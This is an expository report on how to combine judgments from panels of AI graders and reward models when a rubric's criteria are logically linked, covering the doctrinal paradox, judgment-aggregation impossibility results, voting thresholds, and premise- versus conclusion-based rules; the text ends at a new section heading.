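# Combining several AI graders or reward models when the rubric imposes logical constraints

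## Panels of AI graders and the rubrics they apply

An AI grader is an AI system that assesses the output of another AI system, and a rubric is the written list of criteria it applies. Developers use the grades to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Since a single grader may be biased, many developers now give the same output to a panel of graders and combine their grades. This becomes difficult when the criteria are logically connected, for instance when a rubric defines an acceptable answer as one that is both accurate and safe. Majority votes on each criterion can then produce a combined result that the rubric rules out, even if every grader followed it. Legal theorists described this problem in courts with several judges before language models existed, and philosophers and economists built a field around it called judgment aggregation.

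### Graders, rubrics and rewards

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that is given an output and instructions for grading it. It may grade the output on its own, compare it with a reference answer, or pick the better of two outputs. A reward model is a model trained to give outputs a numerical score, usually from records of which of two outputs people preferred. The standard method fits the scores so that the probability of people preferring output y to output y′ equals σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Another model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. The two kinds of grader overlap, because a prompted judge can also supply the training score.

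Rubrics come from educational testing, where they were meant to stop an examiner's general impression from influencing every mark. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models that has not been peer reviewed, represents a rubric as a set of criteria c₁, …, c_K. A grader J judges a response y to a prompt x on each criterion, and a function F combines the K judgments into one reward, F(J(x, y, c₁), …, J(x, y, c_K)). F combines judgments from only one grader, so merging across several graders is a separate step, and the order of the two steps matters.

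A grader's scores depend as much on the wording of the rubric as on the model that applies it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the same language model under two different rubrics as two different evaluators. In its example, a customer-service reply invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. A judge with a vague instruction to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may still give the reply a high score because it reads well.

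In training, the usual F is a weighted sum. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* as Σwᵢpᵢ divided by the sum of the positive weights, where pᵢ is the grader's score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight, which is negative for violations. Other designs build logic into the function. A safety failure may veto the whole reward, and in a method by He and colleagues, described in the survey, a response earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. Mistakes at this stage do more harm in training than in evaluation, because a wrong reward teaches the model to repeat the behavior that earned it, while a wrong benchmark score just misranks the model.

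### From one grader to a panel

Researchers began using panels because they worried about favouritism and cost. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge, typically GPT-4 at the time, with three smaller models from different families: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For questions with a correct or incorrect answer, the panel used "max voting", which seems to mean choosing the answer with the most votes. For scores from 1 to 5, it used the average, since three graders often produced no clear majority. On one question-answering data set, the panel's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run. However, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on another of the three data sets, and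 GPT-4 reached 0.725 on the first when instructed not to overthink.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) also cited favouritism as their reason for using three judges from three companies in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is a problem when the judges are also being ranked.

Panels of AI graders are now common, but there is no agreed way to combine their judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style account, uses a majority vote and treats a unanimous result as more trustworthy than a split one. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public-law examinations, takes the median score of three open-weight judges from three developers, which limits the influence of one unusually severe or lenient judge. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests legal consultation,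 also takes the median of three, but if a judge comes from the same vendor as the model under test, it excludes that judge and averages the other two scores. *DLawBench* also compared the median with the mean across 168,383 sets of three scores and found that, on the two dimensions that call for the most professional judgment, using the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

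*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses the mean score from three models, made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage. The panel was consistently stricter than human experts, and the researchers calibrated it on 300 expert scores. For one benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried a panel of three different models but kept a single judge for simplicity, because both ranked the evaluated models the same way.

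Adding graders to a panel doesn't necessarily add information, because graders can share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel provides about as much information as two independent votes. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), practitioners usually average away disagreement between graders, although it may also show where the rubric can be read in more than one way. Averaging a single score per output also hides which graders accepted which criterion, which matters when the rubric's criteria are linked.

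### Constraints between criteria

A logical constraint is a rule that excludes some combinations of answers. A grade sheet is one grader's answers to all the criteria, including the overall verdict. A sheet is consistent if it breaks no constraint. An aggregation rule takes the panel's grade sheets and returns one collective sheet, or only a collective verdict.

The overall verdict is very often defined by other criteria in the rubric. In the FACTS benchmark for questions about images, a response is accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the rubric, in common knowledge or in the image. One response about a painted alphabet covered all four essential facts but described the artist's signature as white and inside the mural, when it is black and below it, so the response failed. Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in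 67.7% of cases and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%.

The earlier FACTS benchmark for answers based on a document shows how easily a merging rule can go unnoticed in such a definition. It requires a response to be grounded in the document and to address the user's request. Jacovi and colleagues average the three judges' scores for grounding, but they disqualify a response for failing to address the request only if all three judges agree that it fails. The benchmark therefore merges the judges' assessments of each criterion by a different rule, and only then applies the definition of accuracy.

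A criterion may also have a prerequisite. Lv and colleagues give the example of credit for using evidence, at least some of which a response should lose when its factual grounding fails. Read strictly, this rule means that no response can earn evidence credit without factual grounding. Similarly, some criteria apply only in certain contexts. For example, a penalty for omitting a caveat about medical uncertainty should apply mainly to responses that give clinical advice.

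Not every dependency of this sort is strict. Lv and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rewards that cut off dependent credit entirely. It averaged 64.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 when trained with a plain weighted sum. Their own method, which discounts the credit by degrees, reached 72.6. They tested only two small models and were evaluating their own method, but the results are a reason not to treat every "should" in a rubric as a strict logical constraint. Standard judgment aggregation deals with the strict cases.

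Mutually exclusive categories impose a stricter constraint. Cheng and colleagues have their grader label each response to a short factual question as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. Treating these labels as four yes/no criteria means exactly one must be yes. But if three graders choose three different labels, a majority rejects each label, which leaves the response with none (own example).

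When graders compare outputs in pairs, each grader's preferences must be transitive, so a grader that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. Suppose one grader ranks three outputs X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority preference is cyclic. This is Condorcet's paradox, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) attributes both it and the court paradox described below to majority voting on one issue at a time.

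### Three consistent sheets, one inconsistent result

The problem can arise even with the smallest rubric that has a defined verdict. This rubric has two basic criteria, accurate (a) and safe (s), and a verdict, acceptable (v), which is true exactly when a and s are both true. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the consistent sheets, in the order a, s, v, are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). Suppose three graders assess an output that gives advice about a cleaning product. Grader 1 finds nothing wrong. Grader 2 thinks the chemistry is right but the advice is dangerous. Grader 3 thinks the advice is harmless but finds a factual error.

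| | Accurate (a) | Safe (s) | Acceptable (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grader 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each grader applied the definition correctly, but the panel's majority verdicts are that the output is accurate, safe and not acceptable, a combination the rubric excludes. This happens because different majorities accept the two basic criteria. Graders 1 and 2 accept a, graders 1 and 3 accept s, and only grader 1 accepts both. Three graders can submit consistent sheets in 64 ways, and 6 of these, all reorderings of the table, lead to this result (own calculation). This share is not an estimate of how often the result occurs in real panels.

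A larger panel can still produce an inconsistent result. Among 101 graders, 51 can accept a and 51 accept s while only one accepts both (own calculation). Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the probability of an inconsistent result shrinks towards zero as a group grows, but only if its members judge independently, are equally reliable and are each more likely right than wrong on every issue. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, and the assumptions are no safer for AI graders.

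Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces this pattern to the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager and retells their case of a court with three judges. A plaintiff claims damages for breach of contract, and the defendant must pay if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. One judge finds the contract valid but not broken, another finds it broken but not valid, and the third finds both. If the judges vote on the case itself, they reject damages by two to one. If they vote on each issue, majorities find that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, so damages are due. This is the table above with "valid" in place of "accurate", "breach" in place of "safe" and "damages" in place of "acceptable". Kornhauser and Sager called the conflict between the two methods the doctrinal paradox. Mongin sees merit in both, since voting on the case respects the judges'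 final views and voting on the issues gives the court reasons for its ruling.

The philosopher Philip Pettit then extended the case to any group that decides on the basis of reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma. His version emphasizes the contradiction within the whole set of statements the group accepts more than the clash between two procedures. In the contract case, the group accepts that the contract was valid, that there was a breach, and that damages are due exactly when both hold, but also that damages are not due. List and Pettit developed this into a general theory by treating the aggregation rule as a mathematical function from individual judgments to collective ones, and proved that no such function can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions at once.

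In Pettit's version, the group also judges the legal rule itself. A rubric is usually simpler, because its author fixes the rule and the graders only apply it. But graders may read the rule differently, and then they disagree about how the criteria are linked. Dietrich and List's framework covers that case too, by treating the choice of rule as one more issue to judge. They mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as an application, but they prove theorems about groups in general and report no measurements on AI panels.

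Combining numerical scores can also break logical constraints. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must be the product of the other two. Each expert's figures meet this constraint, but the medians don't. The median output per worker is €106,000 and the median workforce is 26 million, which gives €2,756 billion, while the median GDP is €2,900 billion. The averages don't match either, with €3,090 billion against about €3,016 billion. If a rubric's total is a weighted sum with fixed weights, averaging keeps the total consistent with the criterion scores, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. Taking medians can still make them inconsistent. If three graders give two criteria the scores (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), the median on each criterion is 0, but the median total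 is 1 (own calculation).

The table raises three questions for anyone who runs a panel. First, how should the panel merge its sheets? Voting on accuracy and safety and then applying the definition lets the output pass, while voting on the verdict alone blocks it. Second, how far can one bad grader, whether faulty, biased or controlled by an adversary, move the result? The majorities for accuracy and safety are both two to one here, so changing one sheet can overturn either. Third, can anyone check a given panel for this weakness in a reasonable time? The obvious check is to replace one grader's sheet with every consistent sheet in turn. The small rubric has only four such sheets, but the rubrics that Roy and colleagues extract from one collection of human preferences have twenty criteria. If twenty such criteria were independent yes/no questions with a verdict that follows from them, there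 would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sheets to try for each grader (own calculation).

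## Which rubrics make voting on each criterion safe

For many rubrics, majority voting on each criterion can never produce an inconsistent result, so the panel needs no other rule. Whether a rubric is safe in this way depends on its minimal inconsistent sets. These are sets of answers that cannot all hold together, but that become consistent if any one answer is dropped. If an output is acceptable (v) exactly when it is accurate (a) and safe (s), the minimal inconsistent sets are {v, not a}, {v, not s} and {a, s, not v}. Each criterion also adds a trivial pair, such as {a, not a}, but no grader gives both answers.

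### Contradictions between two answers and among three

As List explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009), majority voting can produce an inconsistent sheet if any minimal inconsistent set has three or more members. If none has more than two, the majority sheet is always consistent. This condition on the rubric is called the median property. Both results hold for any panel with an odd number of graders, three or more.

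If every grader obeys the rubric and no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members, the majority sheet is always consistent. An inconsistent majority sheet would contain two contradictory answers, each given by more than half of the graders. At least one grader would then have given both answers and broken the rubric.

For the other half, suppose a minimal inconsistent set has at least three members, including p, q and r, and the panel is divided into three groups, each smaller than half of the panel. The first group rejects only p, the second only q and the third only r, and everyone accepts the remaining members of the set. Each sheet is consistent because it rejects one member of a minimal inconsistent set. But less than half of the panel rejects any given member, so the majority accepts the whole set. With one grader in each group and the set {a, s, not v}, this gives the three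 sheets about the cleaning product.

A rubric author can often apply the test by looking at the form of each rule. If every rule excludes one combination of two answers, majority voting is safe however many rules there are, because the argument about overlapping majorities applies to each rule separately. Prerequisites have this form. The prerequisite for evidence credit excludes only the pair {credit, no grounding}, and a chain of prerequisites excludes several such pairs. The table applies the test to common rules, and the classification is this report's own.

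| Rule in the rubric | Largest minimal inconsistent set | Members | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| v requires a | v, not a | 2 | Safe |
| At most one of several labels applies | Any two of the labels | 2 | Safe |
| a and s together imply v | a, s, not v | 3 | Unsafe |
| v holds exactly when all of m criteria hold (m ≥ 2) | All m criteria, not v | m + 1 | Unsafe |
| Exactly one of k labels applies (k ≥ 3) | A no to every label | k | Unsafe |
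| Graders rank k outputs (k ≥ 3) | A preference cycle through all k | k | Unsafe |

A rubric that allows at most one label is safe, but adding just one more rule, that some label must apply, can make it unsafe. Long rubrics are harder to judge by eye because rules that are each consistent alone can contradict each other when combined, and checking for this can take a lot of computation.

The definition of "acceptable" combines three rules: v requires a, v requires s, and a and s together imply v. Only the last rule takes three answers to violate, so dropping it and keeping the other two removes the paradox. Graders may then submit a fifth sheet, (1,1,0), which is the majority result for the cleaning product.

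Accuracy and safety are still necessary for acceptance, but the rubric no longer guarantees that an output with both will pass. The panel never accepts an output it has found inaccurate or unsafe, but it can reject an output without finding any fault that the rubric names. This may suit a filter between a model and its users, if wrongly passing an output does more harm than wrongly blocking one. It suits training less well, because the model can lose reward for reasons the criterion scores don't show. The developer also can't always compute the verdict from the criteria any more, because an output judged accurate and safe may be accepted or rejected.

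### Whether a different rule would help

When a panel judges two independent criteria and their conjunction, no rule for combining the graders' sheets, majority or otherwise, meets all four conditions that List and Pettit (2002) set in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. The rule must work for every possible combination of complete and consistent sheets (universal domain). It must return a sheet that answers every criterion and breaks no constraint (collective rationality). It must give the same result if two graders swap sheets (anonymity). The panel's answer on each criterion must depend only on the graders' answers on that criterion, in the same way for every criterion (systematicity). List notes that the same impossibility holds when the third criterion joins the first two with "or" or "if … then" instead of "and".

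Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It applies to negative answers as well as positive ones, so the support that suffices for "safe" must also suffice for "not safe". Rubric authors often have good reason to want different thresholds. Under a veto rule, for example, the panel answers yes to a criterion only if every grader does, and otherwise answers no. The panel then accepts v exactly when every grader accepts v, meaning every grader accepts both a and s. The result always fits the definition, leaves nothing undecided and treats all graders alike. The rule breaks only systematicity, because a yes requires every grader while a no requires just one. On the cleaning product it returns (0,0,0), which marks the output as inaccurate although two of three graders found it accurate.

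A panel might also use a different rule for each criterion, as the FACTS document benchmark does. Dokow and Holzman study such rules by dropping anonymity and keeping only the part of systematicity called independence, which means that the answer to each criterion depends only on the votes on that criterion, though the rule may vary between criteria. They also require the panel to adopt any sheet on which all graders agree. As List states their result, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, which always adopt the same grader's sheet, if and only if the constraints have two properties. Mongin adds that the "only if" part needs at least three graders.

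The more important property is path-connectedness, which means that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every answer to every other. One answer conditionally entails another if the first forces the second when combined with certain further answers, and those further answers don't settle the second by themselves. For example, a conditionally entails v, given s. The second property is that some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its answers are reversed. This mild requirement fails only for constraints built entirely from "not" and "if and only if".

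List sketches why the two properties let one grader determine the panel's answers. A group of graders is decisive for an answer if the panel adopts that answer whenever the group gives it and everyone else rejects it. If p conditionally entails q, a group that is decisive for p is also decisive for q. When the group accepts both, the others reject both, and everyone accepts the further answers that link them, the panel must adopt p and the linking answers, so it must also adopt q. If the constraints are path-connected, the same groups are therefore decisive for every answer. By the second property, a decisive group stays decisive when graders are added to it.

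The last step uses two decisive groups and a minimal inconsistent set containing p, q and r. Suppose graders who belong to both groups reject only r, those in the first group alone reject only q, and all others reject only p. The panel accepts p because the first group does, and accepts q because the second group does, along with some additional graders. It must therefore reject r, which only the graders in both groups rejected, so the overlap of two decisive groups is itself decisive. However the panel is divided in two, one side must be decisive, so taking overlaps repeatedly shrinks the decisive group to a single grader.

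This conclusion does not apply to the rubric with v, a and s, because that rubric is not path-connected. "Not a" forces "not v", and "not v" together with s forces "not a", but no chain of such steps leads from a no to a yes (own derivation). Rules other than dictatorship are therefore possible. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) identifies them as oligarchies, in which the panel answers yes to a criterion exactly when everyone in a fixed group of graders does. The veto rule is the oligarchy that contains the whole panel, and it is the only one that treats all graders alike.

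Two changes to the rubric rule out this solution. The first is to have the graders also judge the definition itself, as in Pettit's version of the court case. Mongin shows that the constraints then become path-connected, so only dictatorships remain. The second is to require that some label apply in every case. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) identifies every consistent criterion-by-criterion rule for constraints that depend only on the number of yes answers. When exactly one of three labels must apply, such a rule either copies one grader or always returns the same label. For rankings of three or more outputs, Arrow's theorem shows that dictatorships are again the only such rules that respect unanimous votes.

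Another test doesn't require searching for chains of implication. It checks whether the rubric permits any of three simple kinds of rule: majority voting among three graders, a rule that answers yes when an odd number of three graders do, or a rule for two graders in which some criteria need both of them to say yes and the others need only one. According to Filmus's 2026 paper, which credits a refinement by Szegedy and Xu, if all of these fail on a rubric with yes/no criteria, every other criterion-by-criterion rule that respects unanimity fails too, apart from copying one grader.

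Universal domain can also be relaxed, since real panels may never produce the combinations of sheets that make the majority inconsistent. List and Pettit describe one pattern of disagreement that always avoids the problem. Suppose the graders can be ordered so that, for each criterion, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of graders, the majority sheet then matches the middle grader's sheet, and is consistent because that grader's sheet is. Graders who differ only in severity would fit this pattern, ordered from most lenient to strictest. The three graders of the cleaning product do not, because one objects only to its safety and another only to its accuracy. A panel whose members have different specialities, which is often the reason for having a panel, is therefore more at risk of an inconsistent majority sheet than one whose members differ only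 in severity.

### Requiring more than a majority

A panel can keep the same rule for every criterion if it may leave some criteria undecided. If no minimal inconsistent set has more than k members, and the panel accepts a yes or no answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of the graders give it, then the accepted answers are always consistent.

The proof that the accepted answers are consistent is by contradiction. If they were inconsistent, they would include a minimal inconsistent set of at most k answers. Each accepted answer has fewer than n/k rejections, so the answers in this set would have fewer than k × n/k = n rejections in total. At least one of the n graders would then have rejected none of them. That grader's sheet would contain the whole inconsistent set, which is impossible because each grader's sheet is consistent.

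With k = 2, the rule is ordinary majority voting. The threshold cannot be lower in general. If n is a multiple of k, the panel can split into k equal groups that each reject a different member of the contradictory set. Every member is then accepted by exactly (k − 1)/k of the panel, so a lower threshold would accept the whole set. Filmus's 2025 results give the same threshold. For a constraint that allows at most w of the criteria to be true, a rule is consistent exactly when any w + 1 groups of graders that can each get a different criterion accepted have a grader in common. If the rule depends only on the number of votes, this requires a quota above w/(w + 1), which is the formula above with k = w + 1.

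For the definition of "acceptable", k is 3, so an answer needs more than two thirds of the panel, such as three graders out of three, three out of four, or five out of seven. An ordinary majority of four graders is three, so the paradox cannot occur in a panel of four, although ties can. It can occur with six graders, because a majority of four is exactly two thirds. The requirement grows with the number of criteria in the definition. If the verdict depends on twenty criteria, k is 21, and any panel of up to 21 graders must be unanimous (own calculations).

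The cleaning product example shows the drawback, since every majority is two to one and the panel decides nothing. Three graders can fill in that rubric consistently in 64 ways, and 36 of these leave the verdict undecided (own calculation). No other uniform threshold avoids the problem. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) point out in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that, for an odd panel, majority voting is the only rule with one quota for all answers that always decides every criterion and never accepts both an answer and its opposite.

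Treating every undecided criterion as a no can bring the inconsistency back. Suppose two of four graders accept everything, one objects only to accuracy and one only to safety, so the last two fail the response overall. Accuracy and safety each have the support of three quarters of the panel, which is enough, but the verdict is tied. Marking it as a fail produces the forbidden sheet (1,1,0), while deriving it from the two accepted criteria gives a pass that only half of the graders supported (own example). Since the accepted answers are consistent, the sheet can always be completed consistently, but when there are several ways to do so, the quota doesn't determine which one to choose. Developers can avoid that choice by sending undecided outputs to a human reviewer, but not in a training run that needs a reward for every response.

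### Tolerating an occasional inconsistency

All of these results apply only to panels that never break the rubric. A developer might accept a voting rule that breaks it once in ten thousand outputs, hoping for a much wider choice of rules. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) examines this for the constraint "v exactly when a and s", with the same voting rule for all three questions. It assumes that each grader answers a and s as if by separate tosses of a fair coin, independently of the other graders, and derives v from the definition. If the panel's result is consistent with probability at least 1 − ε, the voting rule must match an oligarchy, or a rule that ignores the votes, on all but a fraction δ of the possible votes. As ε shrinks to zero, so does δ, regardless of the size of the panel. Nehama had earlier proved a version in which the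 bound on δ was proportional to the cube root of nε, where n is the number of graders, so the result became weaker as the panel grew.

Majority voting in a large panel is far from any oligarchy, and under these assumptions it often fails. It breaks the definition in 9.4% of cases with three graders and 20.1% with nine, and the rate approaches 25% as the panel grows (own calculation). Majority voting on rankings has a similar problem. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates that if each voter independently picks one of the six rankings of three options at random, the chance of a majority cycle tends to about 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

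Small panels leave little room for rare failures. If three graders answer by coin toss, any rule that can fail does so at least 1 time in 64 on average (own calculation).

*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extends the result to every constraint on yes/no criteria. The coin tosses are no longer necessary, and some consistent sheets may be more likely than others, as long as every consistent sheet has some chance of appearing and each grader's sheet is drawn independently from the same distribution. Any rule that is almost always consistent is then close to one that is always consistent, though the always-consistent rule may have to treat the criteria differently.

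Their example of why this last allowance matters uses a verdict of "needs revision", defined as the opposite of "a and s". The rule relies on two particular graders. If at most 60% of the whole panel says yes to a question, both of them must say yes; otherwise, only one must. With coin-toss votes in a large panel, about half of the graders say yes to a and to s, and about three quarters say yes to "needs revision". The rule therefore nearly always requires "both" for the criteria and "either" for the verdict, which is consistent. No always-consistent rule comes close to this one if the same rule must apply to all three questions. But using "both" for the criteria and "either" for the verdict as separate rules gives exact consistency. In rubric terms, this is a two-grader veto with the verdict phrased negatively, so tolerating rare inconsistency adds nothing new.

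In the theorem's general proof, the inconsistency rate that guarantees a given closeness is of "tower type", which involves a stack of exponentials and makes the rate far too small to use in practice. Alekseev and Filmus obtain better bounds for some special constraints. They also cover criteria with more than two possible answers, but only for constraints that meet an extra condition.

Filmus (2026) applied their theorem to two further tasks. In the first, each person sorts objects into categories and must use every category, as a grader would if told to use every quality tier. Except with two objects and two categories, a rule that almost always fills every category must either nearly copy one person, possibly with the categories renamed, or put some object in the same category almost every time. In the second task, people judge which objects are equivalent, as graders might when grouping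 responses that give the same answer. Their judgments are consistent if X matches Z whenever X matches Y and Y matches Z. A rule that is almost consistent must be close to an oligarchy, unless it nearly always declares some pair different. Both results again require people's judgments to be drawn independently from one distribution, which must treat the categories symmetrically in the first task and the objects symmetrically in the second.

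These assumptions fit AI graders poorly, especially the assumption that graders are independent. Graders of the same output respond to the same text, so their answers are correlated even if none of them copies another. If half of the outputs are plainly good, half are plainly bad, and each grader is right on each criterion 95% of the time, a large panel's majority sheet will almost always be correct, and therefore consistent. Yet majority voting is not nearly constant in this case, and on each criterion it differs from any single grader about one time in twenty (own example). The impossibility result does not apply here, and a developer with mostly clear-cut outputs can gain from tolerating rare failures.

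Independence is more plausible for a single output, although graders may still share errors. The theorem then allows majority voting to be nearly consistent when it would return almost the same sheet every time, as it would for a clear-cut output. Majority voting can be inconsistent much more often on borderline outputs. Suppose each grader has a 60% chance of accepting accuracy and, independently, a 60% chance of accepting safety. Each grader then has only a 36% chance of accepting the verdict, which requires both. The majority sheet breaks this definition by accepting both criteria but rejecting the verdict 12% of the time with three graders, 35% of the time with nine, and almost always in a very large panel. To avoid this in a large panel, each grader's chance of accepting each criterion must be above about 71% or below 50%. If the verdict requires twenty criteria that graders judge independently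 and are equally likely to accept, that chance must be above nearly 97% or below 50% (own calculations).

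## Voting on the criteria or voting on the verdicts

A panel can avoid an inconsistent sheet by voting on only part of it. Under the premise-based rule, the panel votes by majority on each basic criterion, then applies the rubric's definition to the results to get the verdict. Under the conclusion-based rule, each grader applies the definition to its own answers, and the panel votes by majority on the resulting verdicts. The advice about the cleaning product passes under the first rule but is blocked under the second.

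When a verdict requires every criterion, voting on the criteria (the premise-based rule) can pass an output that voting on the verdicts (the conclusion-based rule) fails, but not the reverse. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) divides a panel into those who accept both of two criteria (a fraction x), those who accept only the first (y) and those who accept only the second (z). The conclusion-based rule passes the output if x exceeds one half. The premise-based rule passes it if x + y and x + z both exceed one half. Neither sum can be smaller than x, so any output that passes the conclusion-based rule also passes the premise-based rule.

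The direction reverses when a verdict requires only one of several criteria (own derivation). Suppose a rubric accepts any solution that matches either of two reference solutions. One grader reports a match with the first reference, another reports a match with the second, and a third reports no match. Two of the three graders pass the solution, but neither match has a majority, so the premise-based rule fails it.

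### Public reasons and fixed logic

The political argument for voting on the criteria is that it lets people challenge the reasons for a decision. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, take this argument from Pettit and discuss it alongside the example of a university department that votes on tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. If the department votes on each criterion, a rejected candidate can see which standard the majority thinks she missed and dispute that finding. If it votes only on tenure, the members may have had different reasons, and there is no collective finding about her teaching or research for her to dispute.

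The same holds for a panel of AI graders. A developer who has the panel's answer on every criterion can compare each answer with a human label, correct the wrong ones and recompute the verdict without running the graders again. The developer can also recompute old verdicts after changing the definition of "acceptable". Neither is possible if the panel recorded only an overall pass or fail for each output.

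Computing the verdict outside the grader also removes one source of error. A language model that reads a long rubric and returns an overall score has to combine the criteria itself. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* that it may skip a check on whether a criterion applies, take steps in the wrong order, or enforce a score limit inconsistently. In their method, GSR, the language model judges only the separate criteria, and a fixed program combines those judgments into the overall score.

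GSR writes this program before any grader receives a response. A language model receives the task, the rubric, any reference material and a description of the required output, such as a score from 1 to 5. It doesn't receive the responses or the correct scores, so it can't tailor the rules to a particular answer. It assembles a graph from a fixed catalogue of parts, using two kinds of node. Each criterion node produces one judgment, without access to the other criterion nodes' answers. Operator nodes convert judgments to another scale, merge several into one, or apply a "gate", which can cap, mask or veto a score.

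Ordinary software then checks the graph and rejects it if it contains a loop, lacks a required input, connects incompatible types of value or includes a judgment that never reaches the final node. The language model gets the list of errors and tries again, up to a fixed number of times, and the system accepts the first graph that passes. This check covers only the graph's form, so a graph that caps the score for the wrong criterion would pass. Chen and colleagues test the graph's meaning only indirectly, by comparing final scores with reference scores.

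During grading, the language model answers the criterion nodes, and the operators run in a fixed order. Suppose a response earns 5 for factuality and 3 for completeness, which the graph averages to 4, and a safety failure then caps the score at 2. If safety were instead averaged in as a third criterion, with a score of 1, the response would get 3 (own example). The last step converts the result to the required scale or, when two responses are compared, picks the one with the higher score. The system records every input and output, so anyone can repeat the calculation from the recorded judgments.

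Chen and colleagues tested GSR on four collections of scored responses, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in the main experiments. They compared it with their own adaptations of three established grading methods, Prometheus, G-Eval and FLASK. They also ran two ablations, versions of the system with a part removed. In one, the judge gives a single overall score. The other takes a flat weighted sum of the criterion judgments that GSR has already collected. The table gives the percentage of responses for which each method returned exactly the reference score, averaged over six runs.

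| Data set | Responses | Best of the three established methods | Single overall score | Flat weighted sum | GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 3,244 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 50.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1,038 | 39.0 | 35.8 | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| SummEval Relevance | 1,600 | 32.7 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| BiGGen | 2,776 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 44.5 |

The comparison with the weighted sum is the most informative because both methods start from the same judgments, so any difference must come from how they combine those judgments and round the result. GSR gains between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points over the weighted sum, but the smallest gain is within the variation between runs, and the experiment doesn't show which operators produced the larger ones. On two of the four data sets, the weighted sum is within one point of the reference score more often than GSR. With a different judge,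 GLM-4.7, GSR matched the HelpSteer2 scores exactly in 36.1% of cases, against 37.1% for the Prometheus-style method.

GSR picked the preferred response slightly more often than OpenRubric, the best of the other methods by the main measure, on two sets of paired responses. The scores were 80.6% to 79.9% on MT-Bench and 83.6% to 83.4% on RubricBench, though the RubricBench difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Two checklist methods, TICK and CheckEval, were right more often when they picked a winner, but they declared a tie in about 20% to 35% of cases.

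All of these experiments test the structure of the rubric with one judge model at a time, so they don't show how to merge a panel's judgments. A developer could feed the panel's majority answers into the graph, which would be a premise-based rule, or run the graph on each grader's answers separately and take a vote on the results, which would be a conclusion-based rule. GSR supports the claim that explicit logic can combine criteria better than a flat sum, but this doesn't favor either rule, because both can use explicit logic.

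There is also evidence that grading criterion by criterion can make individual graders worse. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using one language model to score open-ended answers. In the simplest, the model reads the whole rubric and returns a score in one call. In "criteria decomposition", another model first splits the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an optimizer sets their weights using 85 artificial examples. In the "list-of-items" method, the grader checks each required item in a separate call and the system adds up the results.

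Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from expert scores, as a share of the scale. Decomposition did worse than the whole rubric for all five models on both data sets where they tried it. On 235 school essays, the gap was sometimes tiny. GPT-4.1's error was 0.136 with decomposition and 0.134 with the whole rubric. On HarmBench, which contains responses to harmful requests, decomposition raised the same model's error from 0.098 to 0.235. The list-of-items method did worse for every model on a set of DNA-ordering tasks. On 48 biology answers, it did better for the three smaller models and worse for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

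The RAND results come from single graders using older models, and the decomposed scores were weighted sums, not verdicts defined logically by the criteria. The results are therefore more relevant to how each grader should apply a rubric than to how a panel should combine the graders' answers. A premise-based panel doesn't need a separate call for every criterion, because each grader can read the whole rubric once and still answer each criterion. The results are still evidence against splitting a rubric into many small questions just so the panel can publish more reasons for its verdict.

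### Keeping each grader's judgment whole

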